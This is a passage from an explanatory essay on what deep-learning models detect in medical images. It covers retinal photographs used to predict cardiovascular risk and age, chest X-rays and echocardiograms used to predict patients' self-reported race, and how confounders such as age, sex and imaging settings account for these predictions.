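Testosterone gives the clearest result. The network predicted it with an R² of 0.54, but the formula did better. The team then trained separate networks on women and on men, and R² fell to 0.03 among women and 0.04 among men. Smaller samples explain little of this drop, since a network trained on a mixed sample of half the original size still had an R² of 0.48. The original network had been predicting sex, and its R² was high because men have far more testosterone than women.

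The same pattern was weaker for relative fat mass, an estimate of body fat. The network's R² was 0.43, again lower than the formula's, and fell to 0.23 among women and 0.07 among men.

The networks predicted blood pressure and long-term blood sugar better than the formula did, so age and sex cannot fully explain those predictions. For systolic pressure, R² was 0.40 overall, and the separate networks for women and men had 0.44 and 0.19. Within age groups, however, the original network's R² was between 0.23 and 0.30 for people up to 50, and only 0.04 for those over 50. Some drop is inevitable because people of similar age differ less in blood pressure, and the oldest group had only 152 people. Still, heart risk matters most for people over 50, and the photograph predicted their blood pressure barely better than the group's average would.

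Cholesterol, a main input to risk calculators, could barely be predicted, with an R² of 0.05 or less for every type of blood fat. Prenner (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs*, got 0.02 for total cholesterol in UK Biobank. Long-term blood sugar had an R² of 0.06 in UK Biobank and 0.34 in Qatar, so even a prediction that reflects more than age and sex in one population may be nearly useless in another.

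Prenner also reports that models Rim and colleagues built in 2020 performed worse on UK Biobank. R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for age, from 0.31 to 0.16 for systolic pressure, from 0.42 to 0.08 for height and from 0.56 to 0.06 for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The AUC for sex fell from 0.96 to 0.80. On average, men are taller than women and have more haemoglobin, so if the models estimated height and haemoglobin partly through sex, worse predictions of sex would have made those estimates worse too. A difference in average height between the populations could also have lowered the R² for height, because R² falls when predictions are all too high or all too low.

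### The retinal age gap

Another line of research tries to remove age by subtracting it. Researchers train a model to estimate age from the retinas of healthy people, apply it to other people, and subtract their actual age from the predicted age to get the retinal age gap. If the model estimates a 60-year-old's age as 66, the gap is +6, which researchers hope reflects faster ageing of the body. *Assessment of demographic bias in retinal age prediction machine learning models* (Nielsen, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that link larger gaps to stroke, Parkinson's disease and earlier death.

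Subtracting actual age from predicted age doesn't remove the effect of age completely. An imperfect model's predictions tend to fall closer to the average, so it tends to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate that of old people. With an R² of 0.74 and an average age of 57, a well-fitted model would place 67-year-olds at about 64 and 47-year-olds at about 50. Older people would have negative gaps and younger people positive ones even if everyone's retina had aged at the same rate. Studies therefore need to compare people of the same age or adjust for age statistically.

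Takahiro Ninomiya and colleagues at Tohoku University in Japan adjusted for age and sex in a study of 8,467 people and found larger gaps in those with diabetes, heart disease or stroke, HealthDay (2026) reported in April. But the team had trained the model with long-term blood sugar as well as photographs, so the result for diabetes partly reflects that input. The age estimates were also much less accurate in one outside group than in another. The average error was 2.78 years on the team's own data and 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes, but 8.63 years in another outside group of 4,992 eyes. In that larger group, most of a typical person's gap would be the model's error.

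These people had also already been diagnosed, so a larger gap could be an effect of diabetes on the eye. For example, the lens in front of the retina yellows and clouds with age, and does so earlier in people with diabetes. This could make the whole photograph look like an older person's even if the retina had not changed.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the gap differs between groups of healthy people. They trained models on UK Biobank participants who had reported no illness, using photographs, OCT scans or both. The average errors were 3.40 years with photographs, 4.37 with OCT and 3.01 with both. The gap differed significantly between men and women when the model used photographs, and between ethnic groups when it used OCT. Neither difference was significant when it used both, though the difference between the sexes (p = 0.019) would have been if the team had not tightened the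 threshold to allow for six tests.

Such a difference may arise because men's and women's retinas really age differently, which Nielsen and colleagues consider plausible. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) also reports sex-specific clinical and genetic patterns. Or the model may misjudge age in one sex, for example by treating men's slightly larger optic discs as a sign of age. The difference alone can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has an independent measurement of how old a retina really is. In either case, a doctor who used one cut-off for everybody would flag healthy people of one sex more often.

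Researchers have applied similar methods to dementia. HealthDay (2026) described a study in which Seowung Leem and colleagues at the University of Florida predicted 12 factors linked to Alzheimer's disease from UK Biobank photographs. The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 and R² from just below zero to 0.76, so the team could predict some factors well and others barely or not at all. Several scores that the team derived from saliency maps differed between people who later developed Alzheimer's and matched controls. This group difference doesn't yet show how well the scores would predict the disease in an individual.

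### Do retinal scores improve on the calculators?

In *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (2025), Syed, Trucco and colleagues had data on many more cardiovascular events than Poplin's team. They trained a network on photographs from Scotland's routine eye screening of people with diabetes and tested it on 1,241 others from the same region. Within ten years, 288 of those 1,241 died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack or stroke. The retinal score and the Pooled Cohort Equations, the standard American risk calculator, both had an AUC of 0.697.

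The two scores had a correlation of 0.66, so they shared much of their information. A ten-point higher retinal risk was associated with a 63 percent higher rate of events (hazard ratio 1.05 per point). Among people with the same calculator result and genetic risk, it was still associated with a 34 percent higher rate (1.03 per point). This is better evidence that retinal photographs add predictive information than anything in the 2017 results.

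Syed and colleagues reported that adding both the photograph and a genetic score to the calculator raised the AUC from 0.697 to 0.728. The bell-curve formula above, extended to three scores, gives an AUC of about 0.71 for the calculator and genetic score without the photograph, so the photograph accounts for perhaps half of the improvement.

Some of that half may come from a baseline that fits these patients poorly. The calculator gave them an average ten-year risk of 35 percent, but only 23 percent had an event. The two figures count slightly different events. If the American formula also weights age badly for Scottish people with diabetes, a network trained on people from the same area could improve on it by estimating age from the retina.

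Everyone ages at the same rate, so a score that rises unusually fast in one person might reflect something besides age. Among 1,072 people with a second photograph within three years, the 20 percent whose scores rose fastest had a 54 percent higher rate of later events. However, risk climbs more steeply at older ages, so the people with fast-rising scores may just have been older.

Syed's patients all came from one cohort, and the team calls for external validation. Reti-CVD, a score from the Korean company Mediwhale, has some evidence of that kind. The 2026 review *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* reports a test on about 48,000 UK Biobank participants, which found a hazard ratio of 1.41 after adjusting for QRISK3, the calculator British doctors use. Adding Reti-CVD to QRISK3 modestly raised the C-statistic in the groups the review lists,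 such as middle-aged people. The review describes the absolute gain as small and suggests that it may matter most for people near the treatment threshold.

*Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, also from 2026, reports a similar result. Its model uses the photograph to estimate a standard score based on health habits and measurements. Among 25,750 UK Biobank participants, the estimate ranked people by cardiovascular risk about as well as the Pooled Cohort Equations. It also improved continuous net reclassification, a measure that counts even tiny changes in predicted risk. The training photographs also came from UK Biobank, so this was not a test on an outside population.

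These studies make it likely that photographs contain a little information about heart risk that calculators miss. All of them applied models to stored photographs. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 articles for *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* and still list prospective trials among the field's unmet needs.

### A prospective trial and an American clearance

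The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) describes a prospective trial reported in March 2026. Researchers photographed the retinas of 874 people at ten American clinics and analyzed the pictures with CLAiR, a program from the company Toku. None of the participants had known artery disease or took cholesterol-lowering drugs. Toku paid for the study, and its lead author, Michael McConnell, is the company's chief health officer and also co-authored Poplin's paper.

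CLAiR's task was to identify people with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5 percent, the usual threshold for considering a statin. It flagged 91.1 percent of them and correctly left 86.2 percent of the others unflagged. With 26 percent of participants at or above the threshold, about seven in ten of the people it flagged had a risk that high.

The researchers, however, took the standard calculator's answer as correct rather than waiting ten years to see who had a heart attack. The trial shows that CLAiR can reproduce that answer in new patients at several clinics, which is useful to know, but it could not have shown that CLAiR adds predictive value beyond the calculator's. Wherever the two disagreed, the researchers counted CLAiR as wrong, even if the photograph contained a sign of risk that the calculator had missed. And since the calculator uses age and sex, a program that estimates both from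 the eye would achieve much of the agreement that way.

Regulators have already allowed such programs to be sold. CLAiR received the marks required for sale in the European Union and Britain in 2024, according to OT's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024). On 27 November 2026, Mediwhale (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its software under the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease*, calls it the first US clearance of a retinal program for ten-year risk, and points out that clearance does not show that the program reduces heart attacks.

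Mediwhale trained its program on another label, using retinal photographs paired with heart scans showing calcium in the coronary arteries, according to *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker* (2026). The paper lists the width and twisting of the retinal vessels among the features the program analyses. Training on calcium labels doesn't guarantee that the network relies on these features. Calcium builds up with age and is more common in men, so age and sex would help the network here too. The company keeps the network's design private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what the network uses.

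Whether this matters depends on how doctors use the score. McConnell presents CLAiR as a prompt for people who have never had their risk assessed, not as a replacement for the usual assessment. For them, a photograph that recovers age, sex and some blood pressure information could be useful even if it adds nothing to the usual assessment. But an optician can ask for a customer's age and sex for free, and a cuff measures blood pressure better than a camera does. A fair trial of the photograph as a screening tool would compare it with age, sex and a cuff reading. A doctor who already has those facts and adds the photograph's score could count the patient's age twice, as with the hip X-rays.

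Most of the known predictive power therefore comes from features that are proxies for familiar risk factors. The small remainder in the Scottish and UK Biobank data may come from the condition of the blood vessels, which would make it a real discovery. No study has yet identified the feature responsible.

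## Race from chest X-rays

An X-ray records how much of the beam gets through the body. Bone stops more of it than muscle, and muscle more than the air in the lungs, so the ribs look pale and the lungs dark on a chest X-ray. Skin colour makes no visible difference. Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from the image.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary image networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray almost perfectly. They describe the assumption that radiologists cannot do this as widely held but tacit, and their experiments did not test people. When researchers tested whether specialists could tell a patient's sex from retinal images, the specialists did no better than guessing. For race and chest X-rays, the main evidence that the cue is hidden from humans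 is that radiologists have never described one.

Patients reported their own race, and the study used their answers as labels. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how people see themselves with how others see them, and they note that genes vary more within races than between them. This makes predicting race from X-rays more puzzling than predicting sex from retinal images. No biological line separates races the way chromosomes separate men and women, whose organs could be expected to differ too.

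### What the networks could do

The team used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Together they contain about 680,000 images of about 209,000 patients. Black patients made up 5 percent of the Stanford collection, 17 percent of the Boston collection and 47 percent of the Atlanta collection. The team kept patients recorded as Asian, Black or White. They left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded that category in different ways, and they left out groups with too few people, such as Native Americans.

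They trained a network on each collection, then tested it on held-back patients from that collection and on the other two collections. Each of the three racial groups has its own AUC, which measures how well the network distinguishes that group from the other two combined. The AUCs ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 on held-back patients from the same collection and from 0.91 to 0.98 on the other collections, where the lowest were for Asian patients in Atlanta.

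Networks also predicted race from other kinds of medical images. On chest CT scans, which combine many X-rays into a three-dimensional picture, a network reached an AUC of 0.96 on patients held back from training and 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other hospitals, although one of those tests included only 23 Black patients. The AUC was 0.92 for neck X-rays, about 0.9 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

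Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that got a much lower AUC for race, 0.66, on 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution. Jabbour's group trained its network on other X-rays and then adjusted only the final layers, which may explain the gap.

### Looking for the cue by elimination

Gichoya's team then tested possible explanations one at a time. For some, they tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone, and for others, from the image with that factor removed.

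| What the model had to go on | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Boston | at most 0.61 |
| Disease labels, Stanford | at most 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together, Atlanta | 0.65 |
| X-rays without any recorded finding, Boston | 0.91–0.95 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas flattened, Boston | 0.96 |
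| X-rays with the brightest areas flattened, Stanford | 0.94 |

The last two rows show a test of whether the networks relied on bone density. Earlier research had found denser bones in Black than in White Americans, and bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray. The team capped brightness at 60 percent of the maximum, which turns the inside of a dense bone into a flat patch. The networks predicted race about as well as before. However, the outlines of the bones may have survived, and the team had no way to check how much bone was still visible.

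Another possible explanation was that the networks detected marks left on the body by years of worse living conditions and medical care. If so, race should be easier to detect in older patients, who have had more time to collect such marks. But the networks did about equally well in all age groups.

Next, the team separated the coarse structure of the images, such as the outline of the lungs, from the fine texture. Networks given only the coarse structure maintained their performance until the blurring became severe, while those given only the fine texture did so even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint version of the study, reports that the AUC was still 0.95 or 0.96 at 160 by 160 pixels, and between 0.63 and 0.66 at 4 by 4 pixels.

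To find out where in the picture the cue is, the team divided each Boston X-ray into nine squares. When they blanked out any one square, the AUC for telling White patients from the rest stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Then they trained networks on one square at a time:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

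The model predicted race nearly as well from a square in the top row, which shows the neck and shoulders, as from the whole X-ray. So it was not relying on a single mark in one corner, such as the metal tokens that identified the hospital in the pneumonia studies.

The nine squares of the grid mostly carry the same information. If their information were unrelated, the formula used earlier for the retinal features would give an AUC above 0.99 for all nine together, but the team's networks of the same design got 0.91 to 0.94 from whole images. The squares would overlap in this way if the cue were a property of the entire picture, like its contrast or grain, or of the entire chest wall, like the thickness of the tissue under the skin.

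Networks trained on whole images also did better when they were given only the area outside the lungs (0.85 to 0.87) than when they were given only the lungs (0.68 to 0.74). *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found a similar pattern in magnetic resonance images of the heart. Networks predicted race from these images with very high accuracy, even after the researchers had removed the heart from them. The regions that mattered most included the fat under the skin and artefacts introduced by the scanning.

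### What elimination leaves open

The abstract of the 2022 paper states that the networks' ability "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The discussion section qualifies this, stating that a combination of such factors could be partly responsible.

The argument behind the table is sound, though limited. A network that detected race only through body-mass index could not do better than the index itself. The index predicts race with an AUC of 0.55, so it cannot be the network's main route. Age, sex, disease labels and build together reach 0.65, so their combination cannot be the main route either.

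The weak results for body-mass index and disease labels rule them out as explanations only in the form the hospitals recorded. Body-mass index is one number calculated from height and weight, while an X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, which can be quite different in two people with the same index. The disease labels are fourteen yes-or-no entries, but the image also shows how large the heart is and how far a disease has spread.

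The argument also doesn't cover factors missing from the table. The table has no rows for how the image was recorded, such as the machine, the tube voltage, the direction of the beam, or the software that adjusts the contrast. Leaving such factors out is risky, since matching on age and sex alone did not expose the shortcuts in Badgeley's hip fracture model.

Gichoya and colleagues reply that performance held up in networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. They also think the tests at other hospitals suggest that the networks do not rely on local quirks in how staff take the pictures.

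The second reply works against local quirks but not against habits that hospitals share, and all the hospitals in the study are American. American data is also geographically narrow. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review in which most data for imaging AI came from California, Massachusetts and New York, and none came from 34 states. If 60 percent of Black patients and 40 percent of other patients in every American hospital had their X-rays taken in bed, a program that detected only the bed would have an AUC of 0.60 for race in each of them, and external validation at those hospitals would not expose this.

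But by the formula for combining independent cues, it would take about 65 cues with an AUC of 0.60 each to reach 0.98. Shared habits could explain the result only if there were very many of them or if some were far more lopsided than in this example.

The team's assumption about Boston and Stanford also needs checking. They write that each hospital X-rayed everyone in the same places and by the same routine, "presumably independently of race". But a large hospital has an emergency department, wards and outpatient clinics, which have their own machines and different mixes of patients.

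### An unexplained 0.75

In the paper's summary table, a network trained on Boston X-rays with equal disease distributions has an AUC of only 0.75 for Black patients, which doesn't fit with the other results. The main text does not discuss this figure.

The other results make it unlikely that most of the signal came from differences in disease, although this result could be read that way. The disease labels alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61. If they contributed independently of everything else in the image, removing their share would lower an AUC of 0.940 to about 0.937. Networks also predicted race well in patients without any recorded finding.

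A smaller training set is the more likely cause. Researchers usually equalise groups by discarding images until every group matches the smallest, and Boston had fewer than 2,000 Asian patients. A network trained on few examples does worse even if its cue is intact. Researchers could test this explanation by training another network on a random sample of the same size without equalising anything, as Gerrits's team did when their testosterone predictions collapsed. If that network also scored 0.75, the disease distribution would not be the cause. Without this comparison, the 0.75 is not evidence for or against a disease shortcut.

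### Counting grey values

Several members of the same group then degraded the image more radically. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) kept only the percentage of pixels at each of 255 grey values. These percentages contain no information about shapes, because shuffling an X-ray's pixels at random would leave them unchanged.

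Burns and colleagues did this for almost 300,000 X-rays from medical centres in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis and from the Boston collection. The best program, a combination of many decision trees, distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. On average, X-rays of Black patients had more pixels in a range of dark greys that the researchers link to skin, muscle and parts of the lung, and fewer in a range of light greys that includes bone.

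The AUC of 0.77 was measured on all the collections pooled, which lets a program use the hospital as a shortcut. Going by the sample sizes in the paper, about 18 percent of the Boston images and 40 percent of the rest came from Black patients. A program that recognised only whether an image came from Boston would have an AUC of about 0.63. Grey values are well suited to recognising this because machines and archives set brightness and contrast differently. Within single collections, the highest AUC for grey values was 0.74, in Minneapolis, and in Boston it was only 0.62. Gichoya's networks got 0.98 in Boston from the full image, so the count of shades can be only a small part of what they used there.

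Burns's team also tried to hold the recording conditions constant. They took about 72,000 images from a single model of X-ray machine in Atlanta, then narrowed them to one tube voltage and a small range of exposures. For grey values, the AUC for telling Black patients from everyone else was 0.75 with the voltage fixed, but 0.40, which is worse than guessing, with the exposure also restricted. The two sets were nearly identical, at 26,925 and 26,387 images. Such a large difference in AUC between such similar sets suggests that the training was unstable and that neither figure deserves much weight.

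A network that saw the whole X-ray predicted race with an AUC of 0.99, and the AUC was the same when the voltage was fixed, when the exposure was restricted, and when both controls were applied. This is the strongest evidence so far that race recognition does not depend only on machine settings. The same type of network put patients in the right weight category only 48 percent of the time, so it is also unlikely to have inferred race from body weight.

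Holding the X-ray machine's model constant still leaves differences between individual machines. Emory runs several hospitals, and if these serve different communities, a network could learn to predict race by recognising individual machines or their operators' habits. The team also did not hold constant how the software processed each image after the exposure.

### Machine settings and missed diagnoses

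Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, used two popular X-ray datasets and found that technical details of how hospitals take and process the images influence which race a network predicts. The effects partly reflected real differences in the hospitals' data, where the settings varied with the patients' race. This is hard to reconcile with the presumption that X-rays are taken and processed the same way for everyone.

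*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) singles out the X-ray view as a major contributor in Lotter's work. In the standard view, the patient stands and the beam enters from the back. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff usually bring a machine to the bed and the beam enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger. The view is therefore also a sign of how ill the patient is. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 X-rays, found higher odds of several common abnormalities in the front-to-back view, even after adjusting for age and sex.

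Lotter's finding alone doesn't show that the settings are the cue. Suppose a network detects race from the thickness of the soft tissue over the ribs. Changing the contrast would make that tissue look thicker or thinner and shift the predicted race, even though the cue is in the body. To show that a network relies on a setting, researchers need evidence both that changing it shifts the score and that it differs between the groups in real data. Lotter has some evidence of both, so settings likely contribute, but this doesn't establish how much of an AUC of 0.98 they account for.

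The second half of the study is about a practical harm, underdiagnosis. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this as falsely declaring a patient healthy, and reports that it was more common for Black patients. Lotter reduced this gap with a calibration that doesn't use race or any other demographic information.

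An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a program misses 10 percent of sick patients X-rayed in bed and 30 percent of those X-rayed standing, because it has learned that people in bed are more often ill. If 60 percent of sick Black patients and 40 percent of sick White patients had standing X-rays, the program would miss

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of the Black patients and

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% of the White patients.

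The program treats any two patients with the same X-ray view alike, but it still misses more of the Black patients. When the hospital sets a separate cut-off for each view, so that the program misses 20 percent in both, the gap disappears without anyone needing to know a patient's race.

A correction of this kind can remove only the part of a gap that comes from the recording. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models for gaps in false alarms, the opposite error. It found a statistically significant gap between race groups in 114 models when comparing patients from the same hospital, and in 102 when comparing patients who also had the same X-ray view. These counts don't measure how much the gap shrank, but differences in view don't explain all of it. Such gaps also don't establish whether diagnostic models use race at all, which requires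 different experiments.

### Asking an AI system to describe the difference

A program might be able to put into words a cue that people can't see. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes in English how they differ. It draws 20 images from each set, and a model trained on medical images writes a caption for each. A language model then uses the captions and images to propose differences. A third model scores how well each proposed description matches every image in both sets, and the description with the biggest gap in scores between the sets ranks first. The system repeats this a few times, zooming in on the regions that seem to matter.

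To apply RadDiff to race, Shen and colleagues trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, a third each from Asian, Black and White patients. They then had RadDiff compare the X-rays of White and Asian patients whose race the classifier predicted with more than 95 percent confidence. For the White patients, RadDiff listed implanted ports for giving drugs, breathing tubes at a certain height in the windpipe, fluid around the lungs and large hernias of the stomach. For the Asian patients, seven of the top ten descriptions were of a normal-looking X-ray. The researchers conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction.

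This is weak evidence. On a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets whose true difference radiologists had confirmed, the system's first answer was right 47 percent of the time, counting partial matches as half. On the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, the figure was 23 percent. A cue that radiologists have never noticed is presumably harder to find than any of these differences.

The system can also describe only what radiologists write about. Its captioning model learned from medical images and their descriptions, so it can name tubes, fluid and hernias but not a slight change in grain or in the layering of tissue. It would probably have listed tubes and diseases whatever features the classifier was using.

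The classifier was a poor stand-in for Gichoya's networks. It was right about 75 percent of the time, and the images it classified with the most confidence may not be typical of the rest. The comparison left out Black patients, on whom most of the earlier experiments concentrated. The descriptions also cover differences between two groups of images, but the classifier may not have used those differences. The team could have tested this by erasing the tubes and checking whether the predictions changed.

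Most of the listed differences, such as ports, fluid and hernias, reflect patients' illnesses and treatment rather than how the X-rays were recorded. Gichoya's team had already tested disease labels, including one for medical devices, and found that they carry little information about race.

### Two readings

One possible explanation is that the networks combine many differences in how the body's fat, muscle and bone are distributed, each too small for a person to notice. This is compatible with genetic variation being greater within races than between them, because many weak differences can add up. A single trait with an AUC of 0.60 overlaps too much between two groups to be useful for classifying anyone, but about 65 such traits, if independent, would together give an AUC of 0.98. The differences need not be genetic, since diet, work and medical care also shape the body and differ between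 racial groups in America. The age test is evidence against effects that build up steadily over a lifetime, but not against those that appear in childhood.

This reading explains why the signal appears in X-rays of the hand and neck as well as the chest, why it persists at other hospitals, and why it was just as strong when Burns's team held the machine model, voltage and exposure constant. It also fits the overlap between the nine squares, because skin, fat and muscle cover the whole chest. But researchers have not identified a specific feature that accounts for the signal. They have tried body-mass index, breast density and bone brightness, and none comes close. In retinal images, by contrast, they have found a few small, measurable differences between the sexes.

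The other explanation is that the networks add up many small differences in how the images were recorded, such as the view, the dose, the position of the arms, how tightly the technician framed the chest, and how the software sharpened the image. This accounts for Lotter's results. It also fits the finding that grey values and fine texture stayed informative after all visible anatomy was removed, since grain depends on the dose and the detector. It does not easily explain the result of 0.99 on images from a single model of machine. It also requires the same recording differences to be present in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and in X-rays of hands as well as chests.

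Sutariya and Petersen measured how well race could be predicted from the internal features of networks trained to diagnose disease. When they cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs, the AUC for race did not change on the Boston data but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on the Stanford data. Some of the information about race that carries over between hospitals therefore seems to come from the edges of the picture, which show the shoulders and upper arms but also how the technician framed the shot.

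The same pixel can reflect both the patient's body and how the image was taken. Many X-ray machines measure how much radiation gets through and stop the exposure when they have enough, so a thicker chest gets a higher dose. Processing software then adjusts the contrast to suit the image. A difference between bodies can therefore become a difference in dose and grain, and a network that detects the grain is then detecting the body indirectly. Matching patients on exposure would then remove part of the bodily signal along with the technical one.

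The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. Settings probably explain some of the recognition, given Lotter's results, but the single-machine result makes it unlikely that they explain most of it. The cue can't yet count as a discovery because no one has identified a bodily feature behind it.

### An experiment that would separate them

The experiments so far all used X-rays that hospitals had taken for medical reasons, so the way each image was recorded was never independent of the patient. A better study would recruit volunteers from each racial group, matched on age, sex and health, and X-ray them all on one machine in random order, with the same positioning, framing, voltage and dose. The researchers would save the raw detector data, before software adjusts the contrast or sharpens the edges.

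If networks trained on these data still reached an AUC near 0.98, the signal would have to come from the volunteers. If the AUC fell to about 0.5, despite enough volunteers to train on, the signal would come from the recording. A figure in between would show roughly how much each contributes. The researchers could also run the existing networks on the new images, but a drop in AUC would be harder to interpret, because raw data differ from the processed images those networks were trained on.

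Two cheaper tests would help in the meantime. One is to process each person's raw data with several manufacturers' software and measure how much the predicted race changes. The other uses a phantom, a plastic model of a chest that hospitals keep for checking their machines. Technicians could X-ray it repeatedly with settings copied from the records of Black, White and Asian patients. The phantom has no race, so if a network's predictions matched the race of the patients whose settings were used, they could only come from how the images were recorded. Researchers have already taken a step in this direction with heart ultrasound by deliberately varying a confounder.

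## Race from heart ultrasound, with the confounder varied on purpose

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the beating heart. Doctors use it to see how well the chambers pump and whether the valves leak. The usual measurements hardly differ between racial groups, and nobody uses the test to identify a patient's race.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. They had 433,469 videos of 30,762 patients from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, and 99,909 videos from Stanford, each of a different patient. Patients reported their own race. The main networks used one standard view, which shows all four chambers of the heart.

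| AUC for | Trained and tested at Stanford | Trained at Stanford, tested at Cedars-Sinai | Trained and tested at Cedars-Sinai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Black or not | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Asian or not | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| White or not | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The networks predicted sex well at both hospitals. They were much worse at predicting race, scoring far below the 0.97 to 0.99 that Gichoya and colleagues got from chest X-rays.

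Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction did not carry over well between hospitals. The table supports this only partly. From Stanford to Cedars-Sinai, the AUC for sex fell by 0.08, as much as the largest drop for race, and the AUC for Black patients fell by only 0.03. The Stanford network also identified Black patients at Cedars-Sinai better than the network trained there did, so the videos contain more information about race than the Cedars-Sinai network picked up. The reason may be that Cedars-Sinai had between six and seven videos of this view per patient, so its network was trained on fewer different people.

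### Tying race to sex

In the central experiment, the team chose training patients to control how strongly race was associated with sex. They grouped patients as White or non-White. In one training set, half of each group were men, so race and sex were unrelated. In another, 80 percent of the White patients were men and 80 percent of the non-White patients were women. In a third, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. The number of training videos and the network design stayed the same. The team then repeated the experiment with age, divided at 65, in place of sex.

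The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, rising as race became more strongly correlated with the confounder. The highest value was about the same as the networks' AUC for sex or age. The team then trained networks to predict sex or age while varying the share of each race. The AUC changed little, staying between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age.

When race and sex are fully tied, "white" and "male" describe exactly the same patients, so a network trained to predict race gets the same videos with the same answers as one trained to predict sex. Either network can use signs of sex, signs of race or both. If the videos contained strong signs of race, the sex predictions should have improved as the tie tightened. By the formula for combining independent cues, a sex cue with an AUC of 0.82 and a race cue with an AUC of 0.98 would together reach 0.99. A race cue with an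 AUC of 0.57 would add less than 0.01, too little to notice. The sex predictions stayed flat while the race predictions improved, which suggests that the networks found little in these videos that indicates race itself and were detecting sex instead.

This reasoning assumes that race and sex were linked in the test patients as they were in the training patients. That must be true for the race predictions, because a network that has learned only sex gets an AUC of 0.50 for race when both racial groups have the same proportion of men. If the test patients for the sex predictions had no such link, a strong race cue would have lowered the AUC for sex to about 0.6. The AUC did not drop, so the flat result is informative with or without the link.

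### How much sex alone can explain

Duffy and colleagues do not calculate how high an AUC for race a given imbalance between the sexes could produce, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose a score reflects nothing but sex and ranks a random man above a random woman with probability A. Men make up a share p₁ of the White patients and p₀ of the non-White patients. Now draw one patient from each group:

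- With probability p₁(1 − p₀), the White patient is a man and the other a woman. The White patient then gets the higher score with probability A.
- With probability p₀(1 − p₁), it is the other way round, and the White patient gets the higher score with probability 1 − A.
- Otherwise they are of the same sex, and the order is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives

AUC for race = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀)(A − 0.5).

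With A at 0.85, the formula gives these values:

| Men among White patients | Men among non-White patients | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.57 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.85 |

So an 80/20 split could produce an AUC similar to Duffy's better results without any information about race. But the real groups are much more alike. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5 percent of the White patients and 54.1 percent of the Black patients were men, which gives an AUC of about 0.515. Even a network that identified every patient's sex correctly would reach only 0.522.

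The 54.1 percent is the share of men among Black patients only. Judging by the whole Cedars-Sinai collection, the share among all non-White patients may be as low as 48 percent, which would raise the AUC from sex alone to about 0.54. The network's AUC for White patients was higher, at 0.59, and fell only to 0.57 when the team matched the training patients on sex. Sex alone therefore cannot explain the result on the ordinary data.

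### Recorded illnesses

The groups differ more in their illnesses than in their share of men. Chronic kidney disease appeared in the records for 41 percent of the Black patients' videos and 25 percent of the White patients'. High blood pressure was also more common among Black patients (71 versus 60 percent), while coronary artery disease was less common (28 versus 36 percent). The same formula gives an AUC of 0.58 for a program that tells Black from White patients using only perfect information about who had kidney disease.

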